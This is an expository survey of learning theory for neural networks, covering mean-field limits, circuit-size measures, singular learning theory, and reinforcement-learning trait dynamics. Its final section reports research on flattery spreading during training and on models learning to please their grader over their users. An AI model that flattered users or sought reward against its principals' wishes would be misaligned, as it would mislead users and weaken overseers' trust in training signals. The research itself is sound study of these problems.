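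The answer depends on how the network's output scales with its width. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 neurons and each contributes about 1 or −1 at random, so their total is typically about 100 in size. Under the usual scaling, the network divides this total by √10,000 = 100. Changing the output by 1 then requires the average contribution to shift by only 0.01, so the hidden neurons can stay almost as they were. Mean-field scaling divides the total by 10,000, so the average contribution has to shift by 1, and the neurons have to change substantially. These are the lazy and rich modes of learning that Simon and colleagues describe.

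In the lazy limit of infinite width, the network becomes a fixed method of comparing inputs. Such methods provably need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, although small networks can compute them. Researchers expected the mean-field limit to do better, but they did not know whether an infinitely wide network would learn the same functions as a finite one.

Vaintrob and Hänni measure a function's complexity by how unlikely random weights are to compute it. For a network of width N, they define

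s = −(1/N) log P(a random network has error at most ε)

and let N grow without limit. They call s the reduced entropy. Suppose each neuron has a one-in-a-million chance of getting suitable weights. The chance that all N neurons do so is 10^(−6N), which shrinks rapidly as N grows, but the cost per neuron stays at log 10⁶, or about 13.8.

They prove that four conditions are equivalent for a function of d bits and networks of some fixed depth. The conditions are that a Bayesian learner of infinite width can learn the function from polynomially many examples, that a Bayesian learner of some polynomial width can do so, that some network of polynomial width with weights of polynomial size computes the function almost without error, and that s is polynomial in d.

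### Cloning and sampling neurons

Half of the proof turns a small network into a wide one by copying its neurons. The XOR network of Goodfellow and his co-authors computes h₁ − 2h₂. To build a version with 1,000 hidden neurons under mean-field scaling, we can use 500 copies of h₁ with outgoing weights of 2 and 500 copies of h₂ with outgoing weights of −4:

(500 × 2h₁ − 500 × 4h₂) / 1,000 = h₁ − 2h₂

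The copies only need to be approximately right. A wider network needs more copies but no new kinds of neuron, so the entropy per neuron stays bounded. Any function that a small network computes therefore has a small reduced entropy.

The other half of the proof turns a wide network into a narrow one by sampling its neurons. Suppose a network with one hidden layer receives 100 bits, and its output is the average of its neurons' contributions, each between −1 and 1. A random sample of 15,000 neurons reproduces the output to within 0.1 on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at once, with probability above 99%. Deeper networks are harder to sample because the data affect the neurons in every layer. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that when the reduced entropy is small, it is enough to preserve a limited number of directions in each layer and fill the rest with fresh random noise.

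The sampling step explains why infinite width does not require infinitely many examples. If every wide network that the learner favours behaves like a member of a fixed family of narrow ones, the learner needs only enough examples to rule out the bad members of that family. The standard estimate of the number of examples a Bayesian learner needs is roughly the negative logarithm of the function's prior probability, which here is N × s and becomes infinite with the width.

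### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob describes the mean-field limit informally by saying that neurons have jobs. Each layer has a limited number of jobs and an unlimited number of neurons to do them. The weight between two neurons is random, but its distribution depends only on their jobs. In the widened XOR network, half of the neurons count the ones and the other half detect two ones. If a deep network computes a Boolean circuit, the jobs in a layer can correspond to gates, and each neuron takes input from the neurons whose jobs correspond to the gates below.

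This link between circuits and learning is attractive because it would explain how interchangeable neurons could carry out a precise algorithm. It also allows for the redundancy that makes circuits hard to isolate, since no single neuron is essential to its job. But the theorem does not prove that trained networks divide their neurons in this way. It compares which functions the learners can learn, and networks can compute the same function with neurons doing different jobs, as the counting and comparing networks for XOR do.

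Modular addition provides some encouragement. Vaintrob points out that narrow networks trained by gradient descent and infinitely wide mean-field models both do it using angles and frequencies. But he does not expect the theory to cover everything. It averages over countless interchangeable neurons, so it will probably miss circuits that depend on one neuron or a few specialised ones, as many circuits in vision models seem to.

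### How far the theorem is from a circuit theorem

A network of polynomial width and limited precision is equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size, so the theorem comes close to showing that a function is learnable exactly when a small circuit computes it. Vaintrob and Hänni do not state it that way because their theorem fixes the network's depth, while the depth of a polynomial-size circuit can grow with the number of inputs. Their constructions also do not preserve depth.

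The bounds also grow very quickly with depth. If each layer multiplied the required number of examples by d², a function of d = 100 bits would need 10⁸ examples with two layers and 10⁴⁰ with ten. The bound is polynomial in d for any fixed depth, but with ten layers it is too large to be useful in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the activation function is bounded. A ReLU has no upper bound, but one can cap it at a high value, so this condition is mild. The assumption about the inputs is more restrictive, since the structure of real data can make a function much easier or harder to learn.

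The biggest difference from ordinary training is the learner. It gives each network a weight of

prior probability × e^(−NβL)

where L is the network's training error and β is a constant. (Without the factor N, the prior would overwhelm the data in a very wide network.) The theorem says how many examples this learner needs, but not how long a computer would take to find the networks it favours. Vaintrob and Hänni state that they do not claim that arbitrary training algorithms find them.

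### The XOR of 1,000 bits

*A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a forum post with slides from a talk by Hänni, says that Bayesian neural networks favour functions with small circuits. A commenter asked whether such a network, with tens of layers and thousands of neurons in each, could therefore learn the parity (XOR) of 1,000 bits. This function needs only 999 two-input XOR gates, which fit into ten layers.

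Hänni answered yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. Vaintrob added that Hänni had a construction for it with a depth of only 2, and that the negative answer applies to the XOR of a hidden subset of the bits. The answers are compatible because a learner that could compare every subset would need only just over 1,000 examples, whereas the gradients for the XOR of many bits contain almost no information about which bits are in the subset.

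Gradient descent with the right kind of noise added approximates Bayesian learning if it runs for long enough. The barrier for parity suggests that this can take impossibly long. The distribution of random networks can therefore be biased toward small circuits without this bias helping gradient descent reach them.

Vaintrob also discussed XOR "with advice", in which the network must output the intermediate XORs as well as the final one, much as in Kim and Suzuki's experiments. Lazy networks still provably need an exponential amount of data or time, but ordinary training works in practice. He hopes to extend the mean-field results to this kind of training.

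Vaintrob's early experiments with a collaborator show that the details are hard to guess. On 8 bits, the first layer had already begun to learn the final parity. On 16 bits, the network clearly learned the XORs of groups of 4 and 8 bits in its early layers before combining them. Vaintrob called this difference weird. Both tasks have the same kind of tree-shaped circuit, so a theory that predicted which circuits form would have to explain why the network learned them differently.

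### Jacot's measure of circuit size

Arthur Jacot of New York University tries to bring circuit size closer to something that gradient descent could minimise. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, considers functions with real-valued inputs and outputs, which a circuit can approximate by writing the numbers in binary. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximates the function f to within an average error ε. He studies functions for which

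C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ)

for some constants c and γ. If γ is 3, halving the error may take eight times as many gates.

His main discovery is that for functions with γ above 2, the bound on circuit size is convex up to a constant factor. This means that if any number of functions satisfy the bound, their average also satisfies it, with a somewhat larger c. He calls functions with γ above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo" because estimating an average to within ε by random sampling takes about ε⁻² samples.

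This is surprising because the average of a million functions would seem to need a million circuits. Suppose γ is 3, c is 1 and ε is 0.01, so each function needs up to a million gates. Sampling 10,000 of the functions and computing each to full accuracy would take ten billion gates. Jacot's proof instead splits each function into a rough approximation and a series of corrections. Each rough approximation takes few gates, so a circuit can average many of them. The finest corrections take many gates but are small, so averaging a few is enough. The total is a fixed multiple of one million gates. If γ were 1, the same accuracy would allow only about 100 gates, too few to average the thousands of samples that even the rough approximations need.

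Convexity matters because it allows gradual improvement. In a convex space of functions, moving part of the way from a worse function to a better one reduces the squared error and keeps the bound on circuit size. The usual search for a small circuit lacks useful small steps, since changing one gate can ruin a circuit. No known method of finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying every possibility.

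To connect this space to neural networks, Jacot uses ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the values it receives instead of replacing them. A simplified version of his measure multiplies the size of each weight by its effect on the output and adds the results:

R = Σ |θᵢ| × (average size of ∂f/∂θᵢ)

We can remove most of the connections from a network with a small R. Suppose it has a million weights, each with a product of 0.00001, so that R is 10. If we keep each connection with a probability of about 1% and multiply the surviving weights by 100, the random errors mostly cancel. An error of ε requires about R²/ε² connections on average, which is 10,000 for an error of 0.1. The resulting small network is easy to turn into a circuit.

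This calculation is only approximate, so the proof uses a more complicated measure that also controls how errors grow from layer to layer. Jacot also proves a converse, that a sufficiently smooth function with small circuits has a ResNet with a small value of the measure. Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back may square the number of gates. If the smallest possible circuit had a thousand gates, minimising the measure would therefore guarantee a circuit of at most about a million. The guarantee is much better if the function is a series of smooth steps.

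The smoothness condition restricts digital computation. A small circuit can check whether a number is above a threshold, but its output jumps from 0 to 1, and a ResNet can approximate that jump only with a very steep slope. Jacot's measure therefore penalises sharp switches as well as large circuits. This may be one reason networks can learn graded methods rather than gates, although his theorem does not show that training minimises the measure.

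### What convexity leaves unproved

Jacot argues that ResNet training greedily minimises circuit size, but his theorems relate two measures of complexity and do not analyse training. Ordinary training minimises the loss, sometimes with weight decay, rather than his measure of ResNet complexity, which is also not convex in the weights. He hopes to find a version of the measure that is differentiable, convex in the space of functions and still closely related to circuit size, then use it to prove that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal circuit.

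Even then, convexity would not make the search fast. For example, a learner might search for a hidden parity on n bits, starting from a guess of zero everywhere. This problem is convex, but moving towards any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong parities increases the squared error, so the learner still has to find the one direction among 2ⁿ that reduces it. Jacot's results also allow the network to be as large as necessary. Abbe and Sandon's barrier applies only to networks of limited size, so a proof of convergence at infinite width need not conflict with it.

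Jacot's approach is more promising for functions whose approximation gradually improves as the circuit grows. From measurements of how language models improve with more data, he estimates a γ of about 18, far above 2, assuming that the models learn at the rate given by his theory. If they do, language may require circuits that keep growing as the desired accuracy increases, much as Lillicrap and Kording expected, rather than one compact circuit.

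### Flat directions as a measure of complexity

Vaintrob, Hänni and Jacot measure the complexity of functions, while singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the complexity of a particular solution in weight space. Furman hoped the theory could identify a network's effective program from the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

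The theory measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If the best possible loss is zero, the volume of nearby weights with a loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means a flatter solution. These examples have two weights, a and b, within a bounded range:

| Loss near the solution | Weights with loss below ε | λ |
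|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| a² | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, as it is in the first row. In the second row, b has no effect, so the model behaves as if it had only one parameter. In the third row, the remaining parameter also has little effect near zero, so the model behaves as if it had only half a parameter.

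With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

n × (loss per example) + λ log n

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well and have coefficients of 2 and 5. With 1,000 examples, the first is about 1,000³, or a billion, times as probable. If the first instead has a higher loss, by 0.01 per example, its log probability falls by 10. That is less than its advantage of 3 × log 1,000 ≈ 21, so it is still more probable. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the advantage only 28, so the more accurate solution becomes more probable. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes from simple to complex solutions as the data increase. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, describes such trade-offs between kinds of degeneracy as central to the theory.

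### Programs with different geometry

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, test the connection between flatness and programs in a setting where they know the exact program. They start with a Turing machine M that correctly classifies a finite set of inputs, and a universal Turing machine that runs M by reading its code. They then add noise to the code, so the universal machine may get the wrong symbol each time it reads an entry. The error probabilities can vary continuously, which places the discrete programs inside a smooth space where each exact solution minimises the loss.

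For each entry i of the code and each input x, they count the ways in which a single misreading of that entry would make the final answer wrong. They call this count gᵢ(x). If wᵢ is the amount of noise in entry i, a function with the same relevant geometry as the loss is, to second order,

H ≈ average over x of (Σ wᵢgᵢ(x))²

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs. Errors in entry 1 spoil the answer only on the first input, and errors in entry 2 only on the second, each in one way. Then H is ½w₁² + ½w₂², and the entries affect the loss independently. If errors in either entry spoil the answer only on the first input, H is ½(w₁ + w₂)². This depends only on the sum of w₁ and w₂, so one direction is flat to second order. The loss therefore contains information about which parts of the program work together.

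Error correction has a stronger effect. Suppose a program stores each important bit three times and takes a majority vote. A single misreading then never changes the answer, so every gᵢ is zero and the second-order terms vanish. Two misreadings can still change it, so H begins with fourth-order terms. At a noise level of 0.1, a fourth-order term is about 0.0001, while a second-order term is about 0.01. This makes H flatter, which lowers the upper limit on the learning coefficient.

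Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different coefficients, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one over the other. This answers the commenter who told Furman that only the function matters. The learner's preference also differs from Solomonoff's preference for short programs, because it depends on how a program responds to errors as well as on its length.

Still, the learner in this example infers noisy Turing machines, not the weights of a neural network. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare with the geometry, so they rely on examples, the most detailed of which is a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. They show how to derive the geometry from a known program. An interpretability researcher would need to infer the program from the geometry, and several different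 programs might have the same flat directions.

### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob accepts the theorems of singular learning theory but doubts that they describe real networks, even Bayesian ones. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the theory takes the amount of data to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. In a network with very many parameters, the theory's predictions might become accurate only with exponentially many examples.

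The theory also requires the flatness to be exact. Suppose the loss is a⁴ + 0.0001a². When a is much larger than 0.01, the first term dominates and the solution looks like one with a λ of 1/4. Closer to zero, the second term dominates, and the true λ is 1/2. A Bayesian learner needs on the order of 100 million examples to detect the difference. With less data, 1/4 is more useful than the 1/2 given by the theorem, which describes the limit of infinite data. Almost any small imperfection in a network can have this effect.

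His first example is modular addition. A mean-field analysis of a Bayesian network, which experiments confirmed, found that each neuron draws its weights more or less independently from a common distribution. The network's complexity is therefore roughly a fixed amount per neuron. An integral over the whole distribution determines that amount, not the flatness around any one solution. The amount need not be a rational number, whereas singular learning theory always gives a rational λ.

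His other example is a two-layer network without activation functions that learns to factorise a matrix. The Bayesian prediction depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Singular learning theory works well if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. But in the weight matrices of real networks, the kth largest singular value often falls off roughly as k^(−0.3) to k^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.5, the 100th is 0.1 times the largest and the 101st is 0.0995 times the largest, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob says that the theory's prediction is then wrong even in its general shape.

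He considers this example particularly damning, but it depends on treating one matrix as a model of learning in a whole network, and he admits this is open to question. He values much of the experimental work by researchers who use singular learning theory, including a measure of flatness that distinguished networks that had learned modular addition from those that had memorised the answers. He thinks these experiments measure real thermodynamic properties, comparable to a material's heat capacity, that do not depend on the theory's infinite-data limit.

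Some defenders of the theory have a partial answer. They expect to find the important singularities in simplified, effective versions of the loss as well as in the exact one, and they regard the learning coefficient as the most important geometric measure but not the only one. In the example with a⁴ + 0.0001a², the effective loss is a⁴ for any realistic amount of data. Using the theory this way is reasonable, but the original theorems then give it less support, because researchers have to show which simplified loss applies. Vaintrob himself hopes that singularities might reappear after researchers reduce the weights to a smaller set of relevant variables.

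Critics also question whether a sophisticated geometric theory is necessary, because researchers have known since the 1990s that many settings of the weights can give the same simple function. Singular learning theory turns this observation into precise predictions, but so far nobody has used it to predict, before training, which circuit a large network will form.

### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

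Other theories predict a model's behaviour rather than its circuits. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a language model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during this process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures on a trait, and tests it on several models and training methods. The aim is to find which pressures make undesirable traits more common, so that developers can change the cause.

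The basic mathematics resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, a trait spreads at a rate proportional to its covariance with reward. If a fraction p of answers has the trait, this is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

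Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.6. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, so flattery spreads even if the designers of the reward never considered it. Flattery may earn more because the model happens to flatter users more when it gives correct answers. *Trait Hitchhiking* calls such a trait a hitchhiker. If only 1% of answers contained flattery, it would spread about 24 times more slowly at first. If no answers contained it, selection could not spread it.

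This simple form is exact only if training can change the probability of each answer independently. In a neural network the answers share weights, so rewarding one answer also changes others, and experiments are needed to show whether the equation is useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large test that started from a model that had learned from example answers but had not yet had reinforcement learning. The developers combined how common each behaviour was with its advantage under the reward. They also predicted that average reward would rise in proportion to how much the rewards of different answers still varied. After fitting one constant on a single training run, they found a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains across 318 runs.

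That is a more practical prediction than any circuit theory has made so far, and it concerns ordinary language model training. But it starts from a trained model that already has its behaviours, and does not explain how earlier training produced them.

Such theories can also suggest how the choice of tasks affects a model. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over methods that suit a particular task. Suppose 1,000 updates are spread equally over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind benefits from 10 updates, while a strategy that works on every kind can benefit from all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety in the tasks can therefore make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first.

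The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. They reported that reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to please the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differed, so this does not refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

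A trait also differs from a circuit, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one circuit closes brackets by counting them and another by averaging a signal over the preceding text, as the circuit in Gao and colleagues' model does. If both give the same answers during training, they get the same reward, so selection on answers alone cannot favour either. *Trait Hitchhiking* also tracks traits in a model's activations, which could distinguish the two circuits, but researchers would first have to find the circuits and decide what to measure.
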